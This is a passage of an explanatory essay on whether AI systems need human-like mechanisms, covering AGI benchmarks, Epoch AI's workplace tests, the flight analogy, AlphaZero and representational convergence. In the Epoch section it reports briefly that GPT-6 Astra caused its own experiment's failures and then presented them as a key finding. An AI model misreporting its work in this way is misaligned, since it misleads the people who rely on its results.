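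What this means for core knowledge is less clear. Astra may well have acquired something like it from training data, and developers sometimes train models with particular benchmarks in mind. Chollet can fairly point out that making models bigger barely raised scores on his test by itself, and that scores rose sharply only when models began to reason at length. ARC Prize does not regard Astra as AGI, because the games are small and follow fixed rules, unlike the open-ended situations people face. Still, the systems that passed are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data, which had seemed unable to pass.

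Astra's behavior also partly supports Marcus, who argued in 2025 that models which call on code interpreters vindicate his case for hybrid systems. While playing, Astra wrote itself notes in a compact algebra of its own, recording where objects were and which actions to take in what order. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote small programs for each game, including a maze solver and a model of moving patrols. But nobody gave Astra its notation, so even if symbols are essential, a trained network can apparently invent and use them without symbolic machinery in its design.

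Compositionality has a similar history, and Lake himself supplied some of the evidence. In 2023 he and Marco Baroni trained an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on a long series of small puzzles, each with its own invented words. One word might mean a red dot and another "repeat three times". People who tried such puzzles combined the words correctly about 80 per cent of the time, and the network did about as well and made some of the same mistakes. Lake and Baroni had designed the training to encourage this skill, but the network had no built-in rules for combining words.

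| Critic | What was missing | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lake and colleagues (2017) | Causal models and compositionality | A program called EfficientZero beat the average human benchmark on a set of Atari games after two hours of play (2021), with a model of each game that it had learned. A standard network learned to combine words about as well as people (2023). |
| Chollet (2019) | Core knowledge and efficient learning of new skills | GPT-6.2 scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3. |
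| Marcus (2020) | Machinery for symbols and variables | Trained networks write and run programs and devise their own notation. Whether this refutes or vindicates Marcus is in dispute. |
| LeCun (2022) | World models | Language models were answering questions like the one about the table by 2023. Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games, but these are much simpler than the physical world. |
| Sutton (2025) | Continual learning | Still largely missing. |
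| Damasio (1994), Sutskever (2025) | Emotion, or something that does its job | Value functions are an old tool in AI. No test has shown that feelings are necessary. |

Predictions that AI systems would keep failing without some human ingredient have a poor record. The weaker claim that the ingredient is useful has a better one, because successful systems often ended up with some version of it. EfficientZero's designers, for example, included a component for predicting what would happen next and let training fill in the content. Past failures don't show that the next prediction of this kind will also fail, and Sutton's has held up so far.

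### Ten abilities and a zero for memory

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to measure all the gaps together in *A Definition of AGI*. The paper has 33 authors, including Marcus and Bengio. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which is a somewhat higher bar than matching a typical person. They adapted ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. These ten abilities differ from DeepMind's ten. Each is worth 10 points out of 100.

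| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The memory storage tasks include recalling the name of a person the system met yesterday and applying a formatting rule the user set earlier in the week. GPT-5 scored zero on all of them. A developer can partly compensate by putting everything relevant into the model's context window (the text it can take into account at one time) or by letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they are inefficient and fail on tasks that need weeks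 of accumulated context.

That is a good reason to want better memory. Their suggested remedy is a small add-on module that would keep adjusting the model's weights to incorporate new experience, which doesn't look much like a human brain. So critics can agree that an ability is plainly missing and still propose a non-human way to supply it.

Some of the scores are certainly out of date. For example, the paper counts ARC-style puzzles as part of on-the-spot reasoning, and models have since improved enormously at them. It also judged a score of 100 unlikely within a year. Memory shows less sign of change. In July 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, described a test in which models repeatedly played a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers. Epoch AI saw little evidence that the models learned from experience. Astra's success in ARC-AGI-3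 does not contradict this, because learning the rules of a small game within one session is easier than improving at a complicated one over many sessions.

### When one weak ability matters

Equal weighting can produce a total that hides a missing ability. Reynolds (2025) points out in *From Checklists to Clusters* that a system with 90 per cent on speed and zero on memory storage still gets nine points for its speed. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that totals can mislead. They say that a system with a total of 90 and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile.

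Whether such a gap matters depends on the task. Suppose a job has ten steps that must all succeed, and success at one step doesn't affect the chances at another. The first system below is excellent at nine steps and poor at the tenth, while the second is fairly good at all ten.

| System | Calculation | Chance of finishing the job |
|---|---|---|
| Nine steps at 99%, one at 30% | 0.99⁹ × 0.30 | 27% |
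| Ten steps at 95% | 0.95¹⁰ | 60% |
| Nine steps at 99%, with a tool that lifts the weak step to 90% | 0.99⁹ × 0.90 | 82% |

The first two systems have similar average abilities, 92 and 95 per cent, but the second finishes the job more than twice as often. With the tool, the uneven system does best. The tool doesn't have to work the way a person would. A system with poor memory could use a searchable notebook, for example.

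Retrying can help nearly as much. If the uneven system can tell when the weak step has failed and gets three attempts at it, its chance of completing that step rises from 30 per cent to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. Its chance of finishing the whole job is then 60 per cent, the same as the even system's. Retrying doesn't help if the step has no chance of success or if the system can't recognise its own failures.

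*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead combines the ten scores using averages that penalise weak abilities. One is the geometric mean, which multiplies *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root. On memory retrieval, GPT-5 scored 67 per cent for fluency and zero for avoiding made-up facts, which gives a weighted ordinary average of 40 per cent but a geometric mean close to zero. On the paper's overall measure, GPT-5 drops from 57 per cent to about 24. Penalising weak abilities this heavily makes sense if most tasks need most abilities, but it is too harsh if many useful tasks need only a few.

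Results on ARC-AGI-3 show that a tool can make up for a step a model does poorly, in this case record-keeping. In the standard set-up, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and its best score was 62.7 per cent. ARC Prize then allowed OpenAI's own software to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long histories. With no change to the model itself, the best score rose to 99.9 per cent, at a lower cost. GPT-6.2's perfect score probably relies on similar software, since the leaderboard figure for GPT-6 matches the result with this help.

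People can also lose this ability and keep others. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of Henry Molaison's brain, including much of the hippocampus on both sides, to treat his epilepsy. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new facts or events. Two years later he scored 112 on an intelligence test, above average, and he could still hold a conversation and improve at new motor skills. But he needed care for the rest of his life. His case suggests that a mind that can't form such memories can still reason well about an immediate problem, but can't manage a life or a long project unaided.

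### Testing AI on a real job

Epoch AI has looked for gaps in models' abilities by giving them the work its own staff do. In the first full round, in October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the standards that Epoch applies to its employees. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of them on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

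Even a score of 65 per cent means a failed task, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to design experiments that staff could act on. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was studying, so 22 per cent of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to follow but produced a graph too crowded to communicate much. The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks that required judgement.

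A second round in November included the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that all six models fell short of the employee standard, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results.

These results show that AI can score highly on benchmarks, and even prove long-standing conjectures, yet perform poorly on ordinary professional work. They don't show that AI is less capable than the typical person, who couldn't do most of Epoch's work either. They also don't show which mechanism, if any, is missing. Poor judgement about a graph might come from a lack of relevant training, a weak sense of what readers need, or a failure to check the result. At least one gap has closed without anyone establishing its cause. Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually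 produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch has partly automated that step.

### Learning from less

Children learn language from far fewer words than models do. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of data, estimate that a child encounters at most about 100 million words by age 13. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times the child's total.

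Comparing a child and a language model by the number of words each learns from is not entirely fair to the model, because a child also sees, hears and touches things. LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about as many bytes through the eyes as a large language model gets from its training text. But children who are blind from birth learn to speak fluently, so raw visual data can't explain most of the difference. A model also learns dozens of languages and a great deal of law, medicine and programming, which no child does. Some of the difference also comes from how developers train large models, rather than from limits on what networks can do. In the first BabyLM Challenge, in 2023, the winning models trained on far less text than some of the models they outperformed, which had trained on trillions of words.

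Evolution may account for another part. Hundreds of millions of years of selection have given the newborn brain useful inductive biases, which are assumptions that favour some generalisations over others. This is the strongest argument for studying human mechanisms, since something in them makes it possible to learn from little data. But the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, far too little to specify the strength of every connection in the brain. Whatever evolution supplies must therefore be fairly compact, and engineers might find a substitute for it by experiment.

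A system that needs a lot of data during training can still learn quickly afterwards. Astra was trained on vast amounts of data, yet it then worked out unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people. The need for data becomes a real obstacle for skills that rarely appear in the training data and take months of feedback to acquire, such as managing a particular team or running a particular laboratory. An AI system would have to learn those skills on the job and remember what it learned. The strongest evidence that current AI lacks an ability concerns this kind of learning.

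## The case that other mechanisms can do the same work

Critics of the replication claim argue that even if current AI lacks something that people have, non-human mechanisms can supply it. They appeal to the history of flight, the record of AI engineering, the brains of birds and a mathematical definition of intelligence.

### The aeroplane argument

*Turing Test Considered Harmful* (Hayes and Ford, 1995) describes a Turing test for flight, which a machine would pass if nobody could tell it from a bird by the way it flew. No aircraft would pass, yet aeroplanes fly faster and higher than any bird. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig make a similar point in their AI textbook, where they write that aeronautical engineers don't try to build machines that pigeons would mistake for other pigeons.

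Hayes and Ford thought it made sense for early inventors of flying machines to try feathers, flapping and even beaks, because birds were the only example of what they wanted and nobody knew which features mattered. But in their account, progress came only when inventors gave up imitation and pursued functional goals, such as lift and stability, by any means available.

Another textbook account, *A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that someone who dissected birds, bats and insects might wrongly conclude that anything that flies must flap its wings. The claim that advanced AI must reproduce the mechanisms of human intelligence relies on an even smaller sample, because humans are the only known species with human-level general capability.

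### What the Wright brothers took from birds

The history is more complicated than Hayes and Ford suggest. In 1900, Wilbur Wright wrote to the engineer Octave Chanute that buzzards seemed to regain their balance by twisting their wing tips in opposite directions, and that he planned to control his glider the same way (*Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*). But his brother Orville wrote in 1941 that they had worked out their principles first and then watched birds to see whether birds used them too. Otto Lilienthal, the German glider pioneer whose data the brothers inherited, was clear about his debt to birds and called his 1889 book *Birdflight as the Basis of Aviation*.

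Birds were less help in deciding how large to make the wings. For that the Wrights used an equation:

L = k × S × V² × C_L

L is the lift in pounds, S is the wing area in square feet, and V is the speed of the air in miles per hour. The coefficient k is the force on a flat plate of one square foot that faces a wind of one mile per hour. The lift coefficient, C_L, is the ratio of the wing's lift to the force on a flat plate of the same area, and depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind.

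The brothers designed their 1901 glider to lift 250 pounds, including a pilot, in a 15-mile-per-hour wind. According to NASA, it could barely lift its own 100 pounds. They had used Lilienthal's value for k, 0.005, but their flight data suggested about 0.0033, which is close to the modern value of 0.00326. The lower value reduces the predicted lift by about a third. NASA also reports that the glider produced only a third of the lift originally predicted, so the corrected prediction was still about twice the actual lift.

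The remaining error came from the lift coefficient, C_L. Lilienthal's figures were right for his own wings, which were fairly short and had curved outlines, but the Wrights had applied them to long rectangular ones. In a makeshift test on a bicycle wheel, Wright (1901) found that a small curved surface needed an angle of 18 degrees to balance a flat plate, whereas Lilienthal's table gave 5. The brothers then built a wind tunnel and measured the lift of more than fifty model wings. They used the results to design their 1902 glider, which flew very well.

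The psychologist Gary Bradshaw, in *Invention and Artificial Intelligence* (2005), attributes the Wright brothers' success instead to how they developed and tested their aircraft. Other inventors' machines did not improve on average between 1799 and 1905. Most of these inventors built a whole aircraft and then tried to fly it, so they could not tell from a crash which part was at fault. The Wrights worked out what each part had to do, set numerical targets and tested parts separately. Some of the failed designs copied birds, bats or beetles, but one had about 196 small wings stacked in racks, and another was an attempt to copy the Wrights' own glider exactly. Imitating nature was therefore not the common cause of failure, and the successful inventors did not avoid it altogether.

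### What flight can and cannot show about minds

The analogy does refute the general claim that a machine can reproduce a natural ability only by reproducing the natural mechanism. A gull's wing and an aeroplane's wing exploit the same physical principles, but the gull also flaps its wings for thrust, while the aeroplane uses an engine.

It is unclear whether intelligence has such principles. Ford (2019) explicitly assumes that it does, saying that "laws of thought" apply to any reasoner just as the laws of aerodynamics apply to any wing. Banerjee (2025), in *When Planes Fly Better than Birds*, broadly accepts the analogy but warns that intelligence is more closely tied to goals, values and contexts than flight is. Intelligence also has no obvious equivalent of lift, a single measurable force.

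People with different expectations about AI can cite the same history of flight. The blog post *brains planes blimps and algorithms* describes how a rough intuition about bird wings led to a crude theory, then a crude machine, then gradual improvements to both, and predicts that AI will follow a similar path from animal brains. The roboticist Rodney Brooks compared decades of AI research to balloons, kites and gliders to explain why he thought human-level intelligence was still a long way off. Neither comparison is independent evidence, and Brooks admitted that he held his view first and found the analogy afterwards.

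A defender of replication can also point out that aeroplanes do only part of what birds do. Hayes and Ford doubted that an aeroplane would ever land on a branch or scoop a fish from the sea. In 2021 engineers at Stanford built a small drone that could perch on branches, but they modelled its legs on a peregrine falcon's. If general capability is more like a bird's full range of abilities than like speed or lift, engineers may have to borrow more from nature than the makers of airliners did. They would not have to borrow everything, though, since the drone flew on four rotors.

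### How AlphaZero learned chess

AI research provides more direct evidence. For decades, the best chess programs judged positions using features that experts had chosen, such as the safety of the king. In 2017 Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, introduced AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned without human games or advice. It had the rules, a neural network whose layout suited a board of squares, and random starting weights. It learned by repeating these steps:

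1. The network looks at a position and produces a probability for each move, **p**, and an estimate of the final result, *v*, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win.
2. The program runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue. It favours moves that the network considers likely, that have led to good positions so far, and that it has not yet tried often.
3. It chooses a move at random, in proportion to how often the simulations tried each one. These proportions are called **π**.
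4. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules determine the true result, *z*.
5. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

The error is:

error = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c × (sum of the squared weights)

The first term is large when the network wrongly predicted the winner. The second, summed over all the moves, is large when the network gave a low probability to moves that the simulations favoured. The third penalises large weights, with *c* setting the strength of the penalty. Because the simulations look ahead, **π** is usually a better guide to good moves than the network's initial probabilities. Training brings those probabilities closer to **π**, so the next round of simulations has a better starting point.

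AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, using 5,000 specialised chips. After about four hours it was stronger than Stockfish, one of the best conventional chess programs. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Critics objected to Stockfish's settings, but in a later 1,000-game match under better conditions, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. AlphaZero also mastered Go and the Japanese game shogi by the same method, with a new network trained for each game.

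AlphaZero's mechanism is less clearly alien. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, against Stockfish's 70 million, because its network directed it to the most promising moves. Silver and colleagues call this arguably a more "human-like" way to search. AlphaZero also discovered the twelve most popular human openings on its own. At a coarse level, AlphaZero and a grandmaster both use something like intuition to decide which moves to examine, but they have little in common in the details, since no grandmaster examines thousands of positions a second or plays millions of games.

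Training a program against itself shows that a non-human mechanism can produce superhuman results and still fail where a person would not. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a technical overview, notes that a program that plays only its current self can overfit, becoming too specialised in beating opponents like itself. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo, a superhuman Go program trained in much the same way. He did it by slowly surrounding one of its groups of stones, a plan that a human opponent would have noticed. Researchers had found the tactic by training another program to look for weaknesses in KataGo.

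AlphaZero shows that expert play in chess, shogi and Go does not have to draw on human expertise. But because it is a narrow system, it cannot by itself refute the claim that advanced AI must reproduce the mechanisms of human intelligence.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019) thinks cases like this form a pattern. *The Bitter Lesson* argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge, as in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton attributes this to the falling cost of computing. Over a few years, available computing power hardly changes, so building in expert knowledge is one of the only ways to improve a program. Over a longer period, computers become vastly more powerful, and programs designed around human knowledge often can't make good use of the extra power.

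Sutton's second lesson is that the contents of minds are too complex for researchers to write down. He would build in only general methods, such as search and learning, that can find those contents.

Sutton's argument is a strong one against writing human concepts into a machine by hand, but a weaker one against copying the brain. The losing methods encoded researchers' beliefs about how people think, which may have been wrong. If neuroscientists discovered how the brain learns so much from so little data, engineers could use the discovery as a general learning method, and Sutton's argument would not count against it.

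Brooks replied within days in a post called *A Better Lesson*. He argued that the successful systems still relied on human ingenuity, but in different places. In image recognition, for example, people design the network, label the training pictures, and build in the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears. Brooks added that Sutton ignored energy use and the price of computing. Large systems use enormous amounts of energy, while a brain runs on about 20 watts, and computing power may not keep getting cheaper at the old rate.

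The evidence supports Brooks on the importance of ingenuity. Genewein and colleagues observe that simply giving a crude search more computing power fails in almost every realistic domain, including chess. They estimate that computation per dollar has grown about 1.5 times each year and spending on hardware about 2.5 times, which together increase the available computation nearly fourfold annually. Over the same period, better algorithms have reduced the computation needed for a given result about threefold each year. By these estimates, better algorithms have contributed almost as much as added computation.

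But the ideas do not have to come from the study of people. The networks that Brooks discussed owe part of their design to research on how animals see, while many other ideas were small engineering improvements with no counterpart in the brain. Brooks's reply therefore shows that people still have to design learning systems, but not that they have to copy human mechanisms.

Large language models fit neither side's account neatly. They use a general training method and vast computation, as Sutton recommends, but they learn from text that people wrote, and Sutton has doubted that they are a good example of his lesson. AlphaZero is better evidence that a machine can do without human input but weaker evidence of general capability, and no existing system is equally good evidence of both.

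### Two kinds of clever brain

Animals offer a test in which no engineer could have copied human intelligence. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 320 million years ago, yet some birds solve problems that people once thought only apes could. In a 2018 experiment, Auguste von Bayern and colleagues gave eight New Caledonian crows short pieces that could fit together, none long enough to reach the food. Four of the crows joined pieces to make a longer tool without any training, and one went on to make tools from three and four pieces.

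In mammals, such abilities depend on the neocortex, a folded sheet of neurons in six layers. Birds have no neocortex. The corresponding region of their brain, the pallium, consists mostly of clusters of neurons. Biologists long disagreed about whether the circuits in these clusters came from the same ancestral structure as the neocortex or evolved separately.

In one of three related studies published in *Science* in February 2025, a team led by Fernando García-Moreno tracked when and where neurons formed in the embryos of chicks, mice and geckos. Birds and mammals have circuits that process sights and sounds in similar ways, but their neurons form at different times and in different parts of the developing brain. The team concluded that the circuits had probably evolved separately in the two groups.

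Henrik Kaessmann's team compared brain cell types in chickens, mice and reptiles. Birds and mammals share most types of inhibitory neuron, which dampen the activity of other neurons. The excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, had diverged in much of the pallium. Stein Aerts's team compared the stretches of DNA that switch genes on in each cell type, and found that some excitatory neurons in birds still closely resemble those in the deep layers of the mammalian neocortex. So bird and mammal brains are partly inherited from a common ancestor and partly evolved separately.

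Crows show that sophisticated problem solving does not require a neocortex. They provide much less evidence about computers, because crow and human brains both consist of living neurons that signal to one another in the same basic ways. Crows also lack general capability in the sense used here, so their brains might be missing something that only the human kind of brain can provide.

Convergence can also support the replication claim, because if evolution arrived at similar circuits twice, perhaps few designs work. A 2020 study by Martin Stacho and colleagues found that nerve fibres in the pallium of pigeons and owls run in a grid of layers and columns much like the one in the mammalian neocortex. A defender of the claim could say that birds reproduced an important part of the mammalian mechanism without copying it, and that a capable machine would have to do the same. The claim would then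 be true at a coarser level of detail, but engineers might meet its requirement by accident, as evolution did.

### A definition of intelligence with no people in it

The last argument comes from mathematics. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, after reviewing dozens of definitions of intelligence, summarised them as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned this into a formula:

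Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- Υ (upsilon) is the intelligence score.
- π is the agent, meaning any rule that selects the next action on the basis of everything that has happened so far. It has nothing to do with the **π** in AlphaZero's training.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a laboratory, that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. Σ means that the formula adds up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate.
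- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity. For example, environments with complexities of 3 and 5 bits have weights of 1/8 and 1/32.

| Agent | Reward in the simpler environment | Reward in the more complex one | Score |
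|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9/8 + 0.2/32 = 0.119 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5/8 + 0.9/32 = 0.091 |

Agent B has the higher unweighted average, but agent A scores higher because it does better in the simpler environment, which has more weight. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations.

AIXI, the ideal agent described in the first section, has the highest possible score. Other agents can beat it in particular environments, but none can beat its weighted average. It also explores without being specifically instructed to, because it accounts for the fact that information gained now can increase later rewards.

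The obvious objection is that nobody can build AIXI. Finding K(μ) requires knowing what every shorter program eventually does, and no general method can identify all the programs that run for ever. A limited version called AIXI*tl* is computable, but it considers every program up to a chosen length. There are about 8 × 10²⁸ programs of 96 bits, the length of the word "intelligence" in a text file. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues built a much more practical approximation, which learned noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a small version of Pac-Man without knowing the rules in advance, but this is still far from general capability.

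Another objection is that Legg and Hutter's definition relies on the length of the shortest program, which depends on the programming language, but doesn't say which language to use. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a bad choice can make AIXI perform very badly. For example, AIXI might start by assigning a probability close to 1 to the hypothesis that any departure from one fixed routine would end all reward forever. It would then always follow the routine and never get evidence that the hypothesis is false. Choosing a sensible language requires some idea of what the world is like, so even this abstract definition needs good inductive biases.

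The formula shows that general intelligence without human mechanisms is conceivable, but not that it is physically possible, let alone that engineers would have the resources to build it.

Legg and Hutter's theory is also the best candidate for the general laws that Ford's flight analogy depends on. But the Wrights could measure a model wing in a tunnel and calculate how a full-sized one would perform, while nobody can calculate Υ for a real system. Genewein and colleagues compare AIXI with thermodynamics, which isn't enough to show anyone how to build a modern engine. But they suggest a link with current practice, because training a large network to predict varied data can approximate the part of AIXI that makes predictions. They describe the theoretical case that today's methods can lead to superintelligence as incomplete and inconclusive.

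### Are people generally intelligent?

In *Human ≠ AGI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) rejects the assumption made so far that people are an example of general intelligence. By his definition, an agent is fully general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. An AI system has learned to tell someone's sex from a photograph of the retina, for instance, which people can't learn to do.

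He also quotes a thought experiment from LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cut them in infancy and reconnected them in a random order. The brain would receive the same information, but LeCun is sure that it would never learn to see as well as it otherwise would, because it relies on neighbouring fibres carrying signals from neighbouring points. Many image-recognition networks make the same assumption and would have the same trouble. A network without that assumption would be unaffected, but it would need more data to learn to see.

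A person with a pencil, unlimited paper and unlimited time could carry out any computer program by hand, so in one sense people can do anything a computer can. Yampolskiy instead asks what a person could learn efficiently without such aids. He suggests testing this by estimating whether a task would take a person more than 120 years to learn. His conclusion depends on this standard, but it is hard to dispute if one accepts the standard.

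If Yampolskiy is right, a fully general machine would need more than human mechanisms, though it might still need those too. His argument also has little bearing on AGI as defined here, which needs only the range of a typical person. He uses "AGI" for a far more capable system, which he equates with superintelligence.

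## Whether capable systems come to resemble human minds

A defender of the replication claim can accept that nobody needs to copy the human mind and still expect advanced AI to resemble it. They might argue that demanding tasks have so few solutions that any system able to do them will develop much the same mechanisms, whether or not its builders intend it. Some of the similar circuits in bird and mammal brains may have arisen this way. If this is right, general capability requires human-like mechanisms, but that no longer suggests a limit on AI's power, because training could find those mechanisms without anyone understanding them.

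### Why hard tasks might have few solutions

The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins set out the best-known version of this argument in 2024. Their "contravariance principle" is that, for a network of a given size, the harder the task, the fewer the mechanisms that can do it, and the more alike any two successful systems are likely to be. A program that has to tell ten photographs of cats from ten of dogs might succeed by using the colour of the background, the brightness of one corner or the shape of the ears. If it has to recognise a thousand kinds of object in a million photographs, from any angle and in any light, almost all such shortcuts fail.

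The number of mechanisms that can perform every task depends on how varied the tasks are. If there are 1,024 possible mechanisms and each new task rules out half of those that remain, ten tasks leave only one. If every task rules out the same half, ten tasks leave 512. A larger network starts with more possible mechanisms.

Like the original replication claim, this argument applies better to AGI than to superintelligence. Systems that master tasks beyond human ability could closely resemble one another without resembling human minds.

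Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, proved a version of the principle for neural networks. They call two layers weakly aligned if the activity of each unit in one layer equals a weighted sum of the activities in the other, plus a constant. They call the layers strongly aligned if their units match one to one, apart from differences in scale.

Many networks pass each unit's input through a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A graph of this function has a kink at zero, and the conversions that Yamins and Nayebi allow between networks cannot erase it. If two networks are weakly aligned both before and after this step, their kinks must therefore coincide, which forces the units to match. For a single layer, the result is:

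share of units that match ≥ m ÷ d

Here *d* is the number of units in the layer, and *m* is the smallest number of them that a network of that design can use to do the task. If a layer has 1,000 units and the task needs at least 800 of them, at least 80 per cent must match. If an easy task needs only 50, only 5 per cent are guaranteed to match.

A further theorem shows that if two networks are even weakly aligned in a late layer, strong alignment spreads back through the earlier layers one by one. This requires that the networks have no redundant units and that training does not lead them to certain rare settings. Yamins and Nayebi leave to future work whether brains and real AI systems meet these conditions. The theorem also compares networks that solve the same task, but brains did not evolve to label photographs or predict text.

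A 2025 experiment by Ann Huang and colleagues, which Yamins and Nayebi cite, provides some direct evidence for the principle. Huang's team trained networks with feedback loops on easier and harder tasks. On harder tasks, separately trained networks developed more similar patterns of activity, even though their weights differed more.

These networks resembled one another, which is not the same as resembling people. If hard tasks really force systems towards human mechanisms, researchers should find that:

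- systems with different designs and training data become more alike as they improve
- they also become more like human brains, at least until they reach human ability
- the resemblance extends to fine detail and to procedure, not just to broad categories and final answers
- it appears even in systems that did not learn from people

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. Pictures and text are like two sets of shadows cast by the same things, and a good enough learner might work out what those things are from either set.

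They suggest three reasons for convergence. Each additional task rules out some ways of representing the world, which is essentially Cao and Yamins's argument. The range of representations a larger network could learn is more likely to include the best one. And training tends to favour simple solutions, which makes a large network less likely to learn a needlessly complicated one.

To test the idea, Huh's team needed to compare a model that processes only pictures with one that processes only text. The two models' internal numbers have no common scale, so the team compared which items each model treats as similar:

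1. Take 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions.
2. Run the pictures through the vision model and the captions through the language model, and record the representation of each.
3. For each picture, find the ten other pictures with the closest representations. Do the same for its caption.
4. Count how many of the ten pictures belong to the ten captions, and divide by ten.

If three of the ten pictures nearest to a photograph of a lighthouse also have captions among the ten nearest to the lighthouse's caption, the lighthouse scores 0.3. The final score is the average over all the pictures. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01 on average, because each picture's ten nearest neighbours come from 1,023 candidates.

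Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks represented images more similarly to one another than the weaker models did. Better language models also agreed more with vision models, but the agreement score reached only 0.16, meaning they shared fewer than two out of ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference that still needs explaining.

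They offer colour as a small example of convergence that includes people. Some language models learned about colours from the words that appear near colour words, and the distances between colours in these models roughly match the distances that people perceive. But the hypothesis is about how networks represent the world, so it predicts a resemblance to human minds only if brains have converged on the same representation. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, makes that assumption explicit and infers that models should match brain activity better if they are larger, train on more kinds of task, or handle both pictures and text.

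### Agreement on broad categories

Measures of similarity between models can rise even when the models aren't converging. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two reasons in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Representations with more numbers in them can look more alike by chance. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, and deeper models have more layers to compare, which makes a close match by chance more likely.

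To correct for both effects, they randomly shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, recalculated the score many times, and found a threshold that chance would rarely exceed. The corrected score is zero below the threshold, and otherwise:

corrected score = (original score − threshold) ÷ (1 − threshold)

For example, an original score of 0.4 with a threshold of 0.25 gives a corrected score of 0.2. Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a common measure that compares the overall layout of two representations, but stayed at about 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour measure. They concluded that models are converging on which things are close to each other, but not on how far apart they are.

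*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) showed that even this agreement is fairly coarse. In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other vehicle. When the team compared the same pictures with a collection of 15 million, the agreement score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Both models had closer neighbours in the larger collection, but different ones. A vision model's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose, while a language model's might be a caption about the same make of car.

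Models can still agree in such large collections, where pairs of vision models and pairs of language models scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Agreement between vision and language models also held steady when the team counted the nearest 1 per cent of items instead of the nearest ten items. So vision and language models agree about broad categories but arrange the details differently. Koepke and colleagues would expect this much agreement from models that learned from overlapping parts of the internet.

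They also checked whether the trend had continued, using 55 language models, some of them recent. Models that scored higher on reasoning and general knowledge than those in the original study did not agree more with vision models. The trend partly continued when ability was measured with tests closer to next-word prediction.

The results depend heavily on the choice of measure. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that correcting for chance reversed the trend in one family of language models, from 0.68 to −0.85. It proposes describing what two models share by the full set of measures on which they agree, which seems more informative than arguing over a single score.

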